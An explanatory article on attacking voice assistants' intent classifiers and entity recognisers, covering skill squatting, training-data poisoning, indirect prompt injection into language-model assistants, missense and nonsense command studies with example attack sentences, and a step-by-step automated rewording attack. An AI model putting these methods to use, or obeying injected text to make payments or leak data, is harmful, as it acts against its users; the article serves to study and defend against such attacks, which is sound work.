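# Adversarial manipulation of intent classification and entity recognition in voice assistants

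## How does a voice assistant turn a spoken command into an action?

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, switching off a lamp or sending money. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistants are the best known, and they run on phones, smart speakers, cars and televisions. Several pieces of software work together to turn a spoken command into an action. One converts the speech to text, another uses the text to select the action, and a third picks out the details, such as the person, the sum of money or the lamp.

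An attacker can manipulate intent classification and entity recognition without guessing a password or breaking into a server. They arrange words, names, training data or documents so that the software, working as designed, selects an action the user never asked for or passes private information to a stranger. The example used throughout is a person who banks by voice and says "transfer forty pounds to Alice" to a smart speaker.

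### From sound to a structured request

A voice assistant acts on a command only after its microphone picks up a wake word, a fixed phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Some assistants, including Siri and Samsung's Bixby, also check who is speaking at this point. According to *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), anyone who says "Alexa" can wake Alexa, which checks who is speaking only for certain private operations such as e-mail and purchases.

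Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the sound into text. An utterance is one thing a user says, or its transcript. In the simplest design, the later steps receive only the most probable transcript, so tone of voice and hesitation are lost.

Natural language understanding (NLU) turns that text into a request that software can carry out. Its output has two parts. The intent is the action the user seems to want, chosen from a fixed list, and the slots are the parameters of that action. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, an account by Amazon's engineers of the system behind third-party Alexa applications, compare this to an ordinary function call, with the intent as the function and the slots as its arguments. For the example the result looks something like this:

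`TransferMoney(amount = "forty pounds", payee = "Alice")`

A voice assistant usually uses two models to interpret a command. An intent classifier assigns the utterance to an intent, and an entity recogniser (NER, for named entity recognition) marks which words fill which slots. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues describe this arrangement at Alexa in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*. The recogniser works word by word, most commonly giving each word a tag that starts with B if the word begins a slot, I if it is inside one, or O if it is outside any slot.

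| Word | Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| transfer | O | belongs to no slot |
| forty | B-Amount | begins the amount |
| pounds | I-Amount | continues the amount |
| to | O | belongs to no slot |
| Alice | B-Payee | begins the payee |

The B (beginning) and I (inside) tags show whether adjacent names belong to one person or two. In "send Alice Martin forty pounds", B-Payee followed by I-Payee means one person called Alice Martin, whereas B-Payee twice means two payees. Ruan and colleagues use a simpler scheme that labels each word with only its slot name, or O if it belongs to no slot. The tags don't record whether Alice exists or whether forty pounds is a sensible sum to send her.

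To choose the tags, Ruan and colleagues' recogniser first converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words before and after it. A final layer, called a conditional random field, then scores whole sequences of tags. For a transcript $x$ and a tag sequence $y$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \Phi(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(w^\top \Phi(x,y')\right)}$$

where $\Phi$ collects features of the pairing, $w$ holds weights that the model learned in training, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible tag sequence. Because the layer scores the sequence as a whole, it can learn that I-Payee hardly ever comes straight after O.

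The intent classifier described by Ruan and colleagues represents each word as a set of numbers, adds these up into a single summary of the utterance, and converts the summary into a probability for each intent. Every word contributes to the total, including words a person would treat as filler, so one wrong word can change the result. Speech recognition often transcribes "buy the first item" as "by the first item", and they report that this error alone can easily shift the classification from Shopping to another category, Global. The classifier had been trained on clean human transcripts, which did not contain such errors.

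On a public set of airline queries, the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) fell slightly, from 0.971 on clean transcripts to 0.964 on transcripts with a word error rate of 3.5%. But those errors were accidental, and nobody had searched for the words that would do the most harm.

Once the recogniser has marked the word "Alice", entity resolution matches the word with a particular contact, device, song or account. In Amazon's developer guide *Entity Resolution for Custom Slot Types*, each entity has a canonical name, a unique identifier and an optional list of synonyms, so a user who says "track" gets the entity "song". If several entities match, Alexa returns them all in order of likelihood and treats the first as the best match. The developer's code then either uses the first or asks the user to choose. If the payee list has two people called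 Alice, entity resolution determines who gets the money.

The last step is execution. For a third-party application, the platform sends the intent and slots as structured data to the developer's web service, which returns text for the assistant to speak. The developer can have the assistant ask a confirming question first. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Alexa checking that a passenger who said "Portland" means Portland, Oregon. Without such a question, the request goes through with whatever intent and slots the models chose.

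### What developers write, and how the system matches it

A skill is a third-party application that runs inside a voice assistant. By November 2017, developers had built more than 25,000 for Alexa. To make one, a developer chooses an invocation phrase (the name people say to open the skill), lists the skill's intents and their slots, and writes sample utterances, the example phrases that define each intent.

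*Life after Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a security conference paper on Alexa and Google Assistant, describes a hypothetical skill called True Bank that is similar to the running example. The skill has one intent for checking a balance and another for transfers. One sample for the transfer intent is "Alexa, ask True Bank to transfer money to Alice". With slots, a sample might read "transfer {Amount} to {Payee}", and the payee slot can use a ready-made list of common American first names.

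These few phrases are the skill's training data, and Kumar and colleagues write that a model trained on so little "was unlikely to be of high quality". Amazon therefore split the matching into two parts.

The first half is deterministic. The system compiles the developer's sample phrases into a finite-state transducer, which works like a flow chart. Each word moves the system one step along a path, and the end of the path gives the intent and the slot values. For example, "Transfer forty pounds to Alice" follows the path for "transfer {Amount} to {Payee}". Every phrase the developer wrote is guaranteed to match, which makes the skill predictable for developers and users.

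"Could you move forty quid over to Alice" has no path. Requests like this go to the second half, a set of statistical models that generalise from the samples. In the traditional version that Kumar and colleagues describe, entity recognition comes first, then intent classification, then the resolution of the slots; newer versions predict intent and entities jointly. Several design choices help these models to cope with so little data, and each has a side effect that matters for an attacker:

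- By default the system gives all intents equal weight before any words arrive, however many samples the developer wrote for each. That is reasonable for a new skill with no usage history. It also means that transferring money starts out as likely as asking for a balance.
- The models consult word lists from Amazon's knowledge base (this word is a city, that one an artist). Kumar and colleagues found that models can come to rely on the lists too heavily and learn too little from the language itself, and they adjust the training to discourage this.
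- The samples also feed speech recognition, which combines a grammar specific to the skill with a general language model. The developer's phrases therefore influence which words the system transcribes as well as what it does with them.

Two accounts seem to differ on how far one developer's phrases can affect other people's commands. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from outside the companies, describe a single classification tree that serves all users and takes in every developer's phrases. Kumar and colleagues, who worked on the Alexa system, describe a sandbox meant to stop third parties from degrading Alexa's own functions. In it, a skill's intents apply only after Alexa has passed the user to that skill. Usually the user has opened the skill or named it in the command, but Alexa can also suggest a skill and route the user to it when its own functions cannot serve the request and a skill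 probably can. The accounts are consistent if skills compete to be chosen, by name or by suggestion, while each skill's intents stay separate. Zhang and colleagues' main example fits this reading because it concerns skill names.

### When nothing on the list fits

A skill has a fixed list of intents, but people can make requests that match none of them. If someone asks the True Bank skill about the weather, a classifier like Ruan and colleagues' still divides its probability among the bank's intents, and one of them ranks highest. Such a request is out-of-scope input, which Amazon calls an "out-of-domain request". Jeffress (2018), in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, told Alexa developers that while a skill is active, Alexa tries to match everything the customer says to one of the skill's intents, and a bad match may produce an unexpected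 response.

Amazon's remedy was the fallback intent, which handles any command that scores too low for every other intent. The developer writes the reply for this intent, which typically reminds the user what the skill can do.

A confidence threshold determines when an intent's score is too low. Amazon Lex, a service for building voice and chat bots on the same architecture as Alexa skills, uses such a threshold. AWS's *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores* describes a banking bot with an intent for transferring funds. For each utterance, Lex returns the most likely intent and up to four alternatives, each with a score between 0 and 1. If every score falls below the threshold, which is 0.4 by default, Lex adds the fallback intent.

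AWS also suggests comparing the intents' scores with each other. If the top intent scores 0.95 and the next scores 0.65, the top one is probably right. If they score 0.75 and 0.72, the difference is small enough that the bot should use information about the customer to choose between them, or ask the customer. The scores in each example add up to more than 1, so Lex apparently scores each intent separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them. A threshold can reject nonsense only if all the scores can be low at once, which separate scoring allows.

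An attacker tries to exceed the threshold. A sentence can do this if its words fit an intent well, even when the speaker doesn't mean it as a command. Protection against that has to come from another check, such as the card PIN that the sample bot requires before it reads out a balance.

### What the language models replaced and what they wrapped

*Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, attributes the stiffness of the old "ask this skill to do that" commands to the "fundamental limitations of pattern matching and intent classification". Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, instead uses large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

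A language model produces text and cannot operate a bank account or a light switch on its own. Amazon therefore built a layer around its models to operate the APIs (the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another) of tens of thousands of services and devices. A language model makes software act through a tool call, which is a structured request. For the running example, the call might be `transfer_money(amount=40, currency="GBP", payee="Alice")`, which does the same job as an intent with slots. The model produces the call from a description of each available tool, the user's words and anything else in the conversation, rather than by comparing the utterance with sample phrases.

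For developers this removes the need to anticipate phrasing. Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, presented three kits: one turns a company's APIs into actions for Alexa+, one lets Alexa+ operate a company's website, and one connects another company's agent. Users no longer have to name the service either. According to *Alexa+ Add-ons*, an Amazon developer guide from July 2026, Alexa+ interprets the request, sends it to whichever add-ons seem appropriate and completes the task. The same month, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), the company adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which a service publishes its tools to language models. Amazon's example is a washing machine with 30 cycle options. The owner mentions a football shirt that needs a deep clean and a label that says cold wash only, and Alexa+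 selects the cycle. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote that voice services handled mostly non-critical tasks, but Amazon's 2026 announcement also covers buying things by voice with the card saved in the customer's Amazon account.

So are intents and slots obsolete? Amazon's own documents show that they are not, and that in several places the language model sits on top of them:

- Lex V2 still runs on intents and slots. In AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU*, the company describes an option in which a language model classifies the intent and resolves the slots but must stay within the developer's configured list. The AWS reference for programmers has a field that records whether Lex or the language-model service, Bedrock, interpreted each input.
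- Yoshitake told developers that they could go on creating, certifying and updating skills for the original Alexa, although new tools would focus on Alexa+. Customers of Alexa+ can still find their "Original Alexa Skills" in its store, as a help page, Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+*, explains. An Amazon spokesperson told Lowpass, a newsletter, that Alexa+ would support the vast majority of the skills customers actually use.
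- For music and smart-home services, Amazon rebuilt the inside of its kits around generative AI and kept the interfaces that partners had already programmed against.
- Even the new add-ons start from templates that Amazon defines. A restaurant add-on supports a fixed set of actions: checking for a free table, and making, changing or cancelling a booking. That is a list of intents in all but name.

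For the Lex option, AWS advises developers to give each intent a self-explanatory name and a short, informative description, because stray words such as "Dev" or "Test" in a name can confuse the language model. Names and descriptions now partly replace sample utterances in guiding the match, so whoever writes them can affect which intent is chosen.

Apple took a similar course with the version of Siri it presented in June 2026 for release that autumn. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that a component called the System Orchestrator coordinates the user's personal data, the contents of the screen and an App Toolbox that carries out actions inside apps, and that Apple refined the largest of the underlying models from Google's Gemini. Google has gone further in dropping the old design. It shut down Conversational Actions, its counterpart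 to skills, in 2023 and now offers Gemini for Home, an assistant built on language models.

In ordinary use, the change seems to have helped with phrasing more than with details. The reviewer who used Alexa+ at home for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) could ask for "the light over the sink" instead of naming the lamp, and the assistant could now understand his five-year-old despite the child's hesitations. When he ordered an Uber, however, Alexa+ got both his home address and the destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he asked for it. This is one reviewer's account of one ride, but it shows the system filling a slot with the wrong value when the right one was available and no attacker was involved.

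### Where an attacker can stand

A skill developer is the attacker with the most obvious tools, controlling the skill's name, its sample utterances and slot values, and the web service behind it. Kumar and colleagues explain that Amazon let skills share names so that early developers could not take all the good ones, and left users to tell the skills apart when enabling one. A dishonest developer can try to attract another skill's users by publishing a skill under a confusable name, which is called skill squatting. The developer can then ask those users for a password in the assistant's own voice. Zhang and colleagues knew of no monitoring of what skills' web services did, so a developer could later replace a harmless greeting with a fake security warning. Misdirecting a command can also cause harm by itself, since a garage door stays open if "close the garage door" reaches the wrong skill.

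An attacker who influences training data works earlier and more slowly, controlling some of the examples a model learns from so that it behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase appears. Just ASK describes a possible route through Amazon's speech recogniser. Amazon regularly added transcripts of what people said to skills to the recogniser's training data, along with the recogniser's own output, in which low-confidence sentences were given less weight. Usage can also set the relative weight of a skill's intents. Anyone who talks to a skill can therefore slightly influence how later versions behave. However, Wang and colleagues note that attackers typically have no direct access to the training sets of commercial assistants, which makes large-scale tampering from outside hard.

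An attacker may never go near the device or publish anything for the assistant, and instead write content that it reads, such as an e-mail, a web page, a calendar entry or a shared document. This gave them little influence in the classic pipeline, where the intent classifier received only the user's transcript. But an assistant that can search someone's messages for a cookie recipe and draft a party invitation around it, as Siri did in Apple's demonstration, reads other people's text along with its user's request. Sullivan describes how that text can arrive in the same stream as the user's instructions and function as a command, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. The attacker wants the model to make a tool call on their behalf, perhaps a payment or a message that sends out private data.

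The last attacker is someone who speaks or plays words near the device. They need no account or technical skill, and they control only what the microphone picks up and when. The words could come from a visitor, a video, or a call on loudspeaker. The attacker wants the assistant to act with the owner's authority, for example by opening a door, buying something, or sending Alice's forty pounds to someone else. The wake word doesn't stop them because it is widely known. Distance is an obstacle, since most smart speakers are inside private homes, and voice checks and confirmation questions may be too.

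Much of the research on hostile audio studies attacks on speech recognition, such as noise that people cannot understand but a recogniser transcribes as a command, or faint disturbances inside a piece of music. Manipulation of the intent classifier or the entity recogniser can succeed even when the transcript is correct. Published acoustic attacks have also done poorly in later tests. Wang and colleagues replayed them through a loudspeaker to Siri, Google Home, Amazon Echo, Bixby and Cortana, using ten samples per test. When the researchers uploaded one set of garbled commands directly to the cloud transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, nine or ten out of ten succeeded, but no more than two out of ten worked on any device over the air. Commands hidden in music fooled Google's and Microsoft's services every time but never fooled the five devices. Ten samples is a small basis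 for any single figure, but the drop between direct upload and loudspeaker playback is too large and too regular to be chance. Two kinds of attack that sound like ordinary speech did better. Near-copies of the wake word usually woke all four assistants on which the researchers tried them, and an attack called SMACK, which alters only the rhythm and intonation of natural speech, worked four times out of ten on Google Home and three out of ten on Siri. Wang and colleagues found that signal-processing defences, which clean up or reject distorted audio, do little against such samples.

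## Can a sentence that means one thing to people trigger a different command?

It can, but the evidence comes from small experiments, and most attempts on a real device failed. In a missense attack, people hear unrelated speech but the assistant takes it as a command, even if it has transcribed every word correctly. In what they believed was a first, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith demonstrated this on a voice assistant in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019). They also demonstrated a related attack that uses made-up words.

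### An imitation bank

The three Oxford researchers built an Alexa skill called Target Bank, modelled on a real one from the American bank Capital One. Its three intents were GetBalance, GetTransactions and PayBill. They wrote eight sample utterances for each, all questions ("what is my current balance?") or orders ("pay my bill"). The skill gave dummy replies and ran only in Amazon's test console for developers.

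They also switched on the fallback intent, which Jeffress had announced only in July 2018. In a test in Bispham's doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (2020), the Target Bank skill rejected the single word "hedgehogs" when the fallback intent was on, but matched it to a banking action when the fallback intent was off.

To write their attack sentences, the researchers first listed the content words in the samples, meaning words like "money" and "balance" as opposed to "of" and "the". They added homophones from a rhyming dictionary and then rewrote the samples by hand, in one of three ways:

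- swap a content word for an unrelated one and keep the shape of the sentence;
- keep the shape, but use the content words in another sense or replace them with homophones;
- put the content words, in another sense, into a statement, so that the sentence is no longer a question or an order.

Each method produced two of the six successes they published. They also gave two examples of failures.

| Attack sentence | Sample it came from | What changed | Intent triggered |
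|---|---|---|---|
| "How much ice-cream do I have" | "How much money do I have" | unrelated word | GetBalance |
| "How much dough do I have" | "How much money do I have" | ambiguous word | GetBalance |
| "What is a three phase current balance protection relay" | "What is my current balance" | electrical senses | GetBalance |
| "What is a currant" | "What is my current balance" | homophone (a dried fruit) | GetBalance |
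| "I have spent my life doing this" | "What have I spent this month" | other sense, in a statement | GetTransactions |
| "She didn't clear off on my account" | "Clear my account" | other senses, in a statement | PayBill |
| "I lost my balance on the bank" | "What is my bank balance" | other senses | none |
| "The bill was passed" | "Pay my bill" | a bill in parliament | none |

Two of the successes are weaker than they look. "Dough" is slang for money, so a listener could easily take that sentence as a request for a balance, and Bispham dropped such words from her later tests. "What is a currant" worked because the speech recogniser wrote "current", so the intent classifier never received the word "currant". The other four don't have these problems. The last is the most worrying because "She didn't clear off on my account" triggered a payment intent even though it is a negative statement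 about somebody else.

Six out of eight is not a success rate, because Bispham and colleagues wrote that some of their sentences failed but didn't say how many they tried.

### Why a short list makes weak evidence look strong

Bispham and colleagues suspected that Alexa used both the individual words and the structure of a sentence, and that either could be enough to trigger a command. Their results fit this. The ice-cream sentence had the same structure as its sample but left out the word "money", while "I have spent my life doing this" kept the word "spent" in a different structure.

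The arithmetic of classification makes such partial matches more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues list a maximum entropy classifier among the models they built for Alexa skills. It gives each intent $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the intents on the list, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose someone says something to Target Bank that scores 2.1 for GetBalance, 0.3 for GetTransactions and −0.5 for PayBill. The exponentials are 8.17, 1.35 and 0.61, which add up to 10.12. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06, so GetBalance looks like a safe choice.

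Now take a sentence that has much less to do with banking, so that every score is 3 points lower, at −0.9, −2.7 and −3.5. The exponentials shrink to 0.407, 0.067 and 0.030, with a total of 0.504, and dividing by that total gives 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06 again. Subtracting 3 from every score multiplies each exponential by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The same factor appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

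$$\frac{e^{z_i-3}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-3}} = \frac{e^{-3}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-3}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. GetBalance is 1.8 points ahead of GetTransactions in both cases, so it comes out about six times as probable, even if neither has much to do with what the person said. The 0.81 is the probability of GetBalance given that the speaker wants one of these three things. The list has no option for "none of them", so an utterance only has to resemble one intent a little more than the others to be matched to it.

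This also suggests why "ice-cream", a word unrelated to banking, did so little to protect the skill. Target Bank's custom intents had 24 samples between them, and presumably none contained "ice-cream". A classifier that learns a weight for each word in its samples has no weight for a word that isn't in them. It would therefore ignore "ice-cream", which a person would take as strong evidence that the question isn't about a bank account, and choose an intent based on "how much" and "do I have". This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Amazon hasn't published the weights.

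A threshold on these probabilities would not help, because 0.81 passes both times. Scoring each intent separately would make a threshold useful. The usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the original three scores into 0.89, 0.57 and 0.38, and the lowered ones into 0.29, 0.06 and 0.03, which are all below Lex's threshold of 0.4.

Target Bank had some protection of this kind, since it rejected "hedgehogs". Jeffress mentions an "out-of-domain model" that developers can fine-tune, which suggests that the fallback intent relies on more than a cut-off applied to the three probabilities. The fixed list therefore explains why a skill without a fallback accepts anything, but it can't fully explain the six successes. Those sentences also had to resemble banking requests closely enough to get past the fallback, which they did by borrowing words or sentence frames from the samples. Better detection of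 out-of-scope input would make that harder, but the skill would also refuse some genuine commands.

### The assumption of a cooperative speaker

A second reason, according to Bispham and colleagues, is that designers of voice assistants assume the speaker wants to communicate something relevant. The researchers see no real alternative, because current systems can't process the whole range of human language. The systems therefore can't reliably tell relevant speech from irrelevant speech, and have to treat everything directed at them as relevant. This works as long as the speaker and the device share a context. In a conversation with a bank, "balance" means money, but an attacker can ignore that context and use the word as an electrician would.

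Bispham found the assumption in Google's guidelines for developers of voice applications. The guidelines recommended following the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rules, known as Grice's maxims, starting with the rule to say only things that are true. These rules describe how people behave when they are trying to understand each other. That makes them a reasonable basis for designing a pleasant assistant, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether it should act on a sentence.

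Alexa's handling of skills strengthens the assumption. Kumar and colleagues explain that once a skill is open, the user can't reach any of Alexa's own functions until the skill closes. "What is a currant" is an ordinary general-knowledge question when asked of Alexa itself, but inside Target Bank no general-knowledge intent was available, so the bank's own intents were nearly the only candidates.

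None of the experiments tested this second reason separately, because none varied the context while keeping the sentence the same. Unlike the arithmetic, though, it has a consequence for testing. If ordinary users never say things like "She didn't clear off on my account" to their bank, such sentences will be missing from both the training data and developers' accuracy tests. A system can then do very well on those tests and remain open to attack, as happened with two systems in a later experiment by Bispham.

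People's skill at understanding language also helps the attacker. Bispham and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who observed that people told "He nailed the board across the window" don't notice that "board" has other meanings. Similarly, someone who hears "I have spent my life doing this" on the radio has no reason to think of a bank statement. However, the researchers did not play their missense sentences to any listeners, so the claim that people won't notice the second meaning rests on Miller's general observation. The assistant's spoken reply might also reveal the attack to anyone at home.

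### Made-up words

Speech recognition also relies on the speaker being cooperative. A recogniser combines an acoustic model, which estimates which words could have produced a sound, with a language model, which estimates how likely one word is to follow another. The language model is meant to correct the acoustic model's mistakes. But if an attacker can get one meaningless sound transcribed as "turn", the language model makes "on" and "light" more likely to come next, which helps complete the command.

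Bispham and colleagues tested this on Google Assistant. They began by saying three invented words, "voo terg spron", into a microphone three times, and got the transcripts "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The recogniser could only output words, even when the sounds weren't words. The researchers then tried to steer it towards five commands: "what's my name", "turn on light", "turn off light", "turn light red" and "turn light blue". A program changed the opening consonants of each word to make a rhyme, discarded any rhyme that appeared in a list of English words, and passed the rest to a speech synthesiser. They did the same with the wake phrase "Hey Google".

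In about 2,000 tests with audio files sent directly to the assistant, the researchers found 15 nonsense strings that triggered a command, three for each of five commands. They stopped at three per command, so the success rate of under 1% reflects blind sampling. No string triggered a sixth command, "who am I". In one log, the transcript changed as the recogniser processed a nonsense version of "what's my name", going from "summer" to "what's on Sky", "some months cause pain" and "what's my car's paint" before it reached the command.

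The wake phrase was easier, with 15 successes in around 200 tests. The researchers paired every successful wake phrase with every successful command and played the 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four worked, one turning the light on and three turning it red. All four began with the same nonsense version of "Hey Google", so the wake phrase was probably a large part of the difficulty. The audio files gave the same result when the researchers resent them, but the sounds played through the air did not reliably work a second time.

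To test whether people could understand the sounds, the researchers recruited 20 native English speakers online, and 17 gave usable answers about twelve of the successful clips. Bispham's thesis, reporting the same test, counts 19 usable sets of answers. All 17 correctly transcribed two plain sentences included as an attention check. Eight found no meaning in any of the nonsense, and others heard unrelated phrases, such as "hands off the yacht". Three recognised "turn on light" in one clip, which contradicts the paper's later statement that no listener heard a command in the nonsense. Nobody recognised "Hey Google". Even people who can't understand the clips would probably notice a synthetic voice reciting gibberish in their living room.

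Google's language understanding also worked when the transcription was only close to the intended command. The recogniser transcribed one string as "turns off the light" and another, in the thesis, as "turn right to Red", and both still controlled the lamp.

Bispham later ran a larger version. She replaced one word of a command at a time instead of sampling at random, kept the versions that worked, and combined them into commands made entirely of nonsense. That raised the success rate of fully nonsensical commands, sent as files, from about 1% to between 12% and 64% for five of the six commands. For the sixth, "turn light red", only 3 of 93 versions worked even with a single word replaced. The neighbouring words mattered a good deal. The recogniser transcribed one string containing a nonsense rhyme for "light" as "turn light blue", and another containing the same rhyme as "screen side view".

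Four attempts succeeded over the air. Bispham counts 40 attempts, although her results list only 35 altered commands. Every successful command kept at least one real word, and all five commands made entirely of nonsense failed, so the improvement on the earlier success rate of 4 in 225 doesn't show that fully disguised commands had become practical. She identifies two of the four successful commands as hidden from people, because none of the six listeners understood more than part of them.

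She also repeated the original file tests after six months. Eight of the 15 wake phrases and eight of the 15 commands had stopped working. But 40 commands that had failed before now succeeded, including 24 for "who am I", for which every attempt had failed the first time. Google had presumably retrained its recogniser in the meantime, which removed some vulnerabilities but introduced others.

### Beyond the test console

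Bispham and colleagues acknowledged the main limits of their missense attack study. They skipped the wake word and the phrase that opens the skill, and they used only eight samples per intent, far fewer than a commercial skill would have. They argued that because the attack worked in such a small study, a larger effort could plausibly succeed against a stronger system. That is a guess, which Bispham's thesis tests twice.

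She first built a second imitation bank with five intents, including two new ones for resetting a forgotten password and blocking a lost card. The new intents had 15 samples each, and the other three had 30. She gave the same samples to a chatbot built with Rasa NLU, an open-source toolkit, and added an intent trained on a large collection of unrelated sentences to catch irrelevant input. She typed everything, which ruled out speech recognition errors. Both systems correctly handled five new banking requests and rejected five harmless irrelevant remarks such as "I'll be back in a few minutes".

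Then she tried crafted sentences, one of each type for each intent. Reusing the words of a command in another sense worked for four out of five intents on Alexa and two out of five on Rasa. "I kept my balance in the current" triggered a request for the account balance on both systems, and "your card is an ace" blocked the card on both. On Alexa, "bill of an anchor" triggered a bill payment. Swapping in an unrelated word worked less often, for two out of five intents on Alexa and one out of five on Rasa. Even these counts overstate the method's success, because the one swap that worked on both systems was "tell me the correct balance", which a human bank clerk would also have understood as a request for the balance.

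Five sentences per method is very few, but the contrast with the harmless remarks is informative. A person with a dictionary could still fool both systems, even though the extra samples and the fallback had made them reliable against irrelevant speech that wasn't designed to fool them.

The second test used a real product, a second-generation Echo Dot speaker running Alexa's own functions. Bispham couldn't attack a working bank, so she chose 21 "Easter eggs", joke commands that Amazon had hidden in Alexa, such as "open the pod bay door". Ten fluent English speakers wrote sentences that reused the words of these commands with a different meaning. Bispham had the sentences spoken to the device from about two feet away, always in the same voice, and discarded every result in which Alexa had transcribed a content word wrongly. In 15 of the remaining 147 results (about 10%), the sentence triggered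 the target command.

"Open the door, there's a pod in the bay" triggered the target command, and so did "it may force me to be with you". The best predictor of success was keeping to the command's original vocabulary. Of the 40 sentences that used all the command's content words and added none, ten worked, compared with five of the other 107. The average share of new content words was nearly 10% in successful sentences, based on Bispham's figures for individual sentences, and about 30% in failed ones. Her summary gives the average for successful sentences as 0.1%, which appears to be a fraction mislabeled as a percentage. Keeping the word order or the grammatical structure made no visible difference.

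The 10% figure is the closest these studies come to a success rate, but it needs some discounting. Some of the successful sentences are close in meaning to the original command, such as "are you more like cats or dogs" for "do you like cats or dogs". Others, like "the tell to me is a joke", would sound odd enough to attract attention. Bispham concedes that she had "not formally validated" how people understand the sentences, so the 10% measures how often Alexa responded to reworked vocabulary, which is an upper limit on how often the attack would go unnoticed. Alexa may also match joke commands more loosely than payment commands. One sentence did have an effect beyond jokes in an informal trial, where "buy a coin for a flip", written to trigger "flip a coin", led Alexa to add an item to the Amazon account's shopping basket.

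The follow-up studies did not solve the problem of the missing wake word. Bispham and colleagues thought attackers could overcome it, citing research in which a skill name like "Capital One" is confusable with "capital won". In tests by Wang and colleagues, near-copies of the wake word did activate commercial speakers. But an attack on a skill would have to disguise the wake word, then the phrase that opens the skill, and then the command, and neither of Bispham's missense studies combined these steps. An attack would probably be easiest during a session that the owner has already started, when the skill is listening and any voice in the room can supply the next sentence.

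Neither imitation bank could also transfer money to a named person. "Pay my bill" is a complete command, but a transfer needs a payee and an amount. Kumar and colleagues describe how Alexa can ask for missing details, such as the destination when someone requests a cab. A disguised sentence that triggered the transfer intent without the details could therefore make the assistant ask aloud whom to pay, which anyone in the room would hear. To send Alice's forty pounds elsewhere without prompting that question, the attacker would have to include a name and an amount in the sentence and get the entity recogniser to put them in the right slots.

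## How much does rewording a command change what the model understands?

Rewording a command greatly changed the output of the intent models of 2019 to 2022. In one benchmark, adding a closing phrase such as "please and thank you" halved the share of commands that a model got entirely right. The language models of 2025 and 2026 seem to handle odd phrasing better, but they still often give the same answer when a word like "not" reverses the request.

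A classifier can make two different errors when a command is reworded. It can pick a different intent even though the request is the same, for example when someone says "send forty quid to Alice" instead of "transfer forty pounds to Alice". It can also miss a change in meaning, for example by still picking the transfer intent for "don't transfer forty pounds to Alice", where one added word reverses the request. The missense sentences that fooled Target Bank worked because of this second error.

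A model can easily make fewer errors on rewording that keeps the meaning by making more on rewording that changes it. A model that looked only for the word "transfer" would ignore an added "please", but it would also send the money when the owner said "don't transfer the money". A model that gave every sentence the same answer would never change its answer needlessly, so a test that rewords commands without changing their meaning can't establish that a model understands them.

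### How a program finds a wording that fails

Bispham and her volunteers wrote their sentences by hand. A program can search for needless changes automatically, and a common method has four steps:

1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct intent falls.
2. Substitute. It takes the most influential word and tries several replacements, usually synonyms, asking the model for a new score each time.
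3. Check the meaning. It discards any replacement that alters the request, usually with the help of a second model that compares the two sentences.
4. Repeat. It keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word, until another intent scores highest or no words remain.

Suppose a banking model gives "transfer forty pounds to Alice" a score of 0.94 for the intent TransferMoney. Deleting "transfer" lowers the score to 0.41, deleting "to" lowers it to 0.79, and deleting "pounds" to 0.86. The attack program therefore changes "transfer" first, then "to", then "pounds", and leaves the name and the number as they are.

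| Sentence tried | Score for TransferMoney | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| send forty pounds to Alice | 0.90 | drops it, because "shift" does better |
| shift forty pounds to Alice | 0.58 | keeps "shift" |
| shift forty pounds from Alice | 0.31 | discards it, because the money would move the other way |
| shift forty quid to Alice | 0.37 | stops, because PayBill now scores 0.45 |

A British bank clerk would carry out the last sentence without a second thought, but the model would try to pay a bill.

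Reported success rates depend heavily on whether researchers check that a reworded command keeps its meaning. In *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, Le, Le and colleagues (2022) ran published attacks on an intent classifier for German requests to a commercial assistant. The classifier was built on BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers of the period used. An attack called DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed the classifier's answer in 92% of attempts. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers also required that a paraphrase detector classified the meaning as preserved. For TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, it fell from 43% to 10%. On an English data set, TextFooler turned a request to rate a book into "rhythm lamy of santa fe 5 of 6 celebs", which no user would say.

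The search also needs the model's scores, and someone talking to a smart speaker sees only what the speaker does. A developer testing a bot on Amazon Lex gets scores, so this kind of attack is mostly a tool for testing one's own model. Outsiders could run the search on a substitute model and hope that the wording also works on the real one. Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* that attacks have carried over between models. Even without an attacker, an ordinary user might say any of the failing sentences and be misunderstood.

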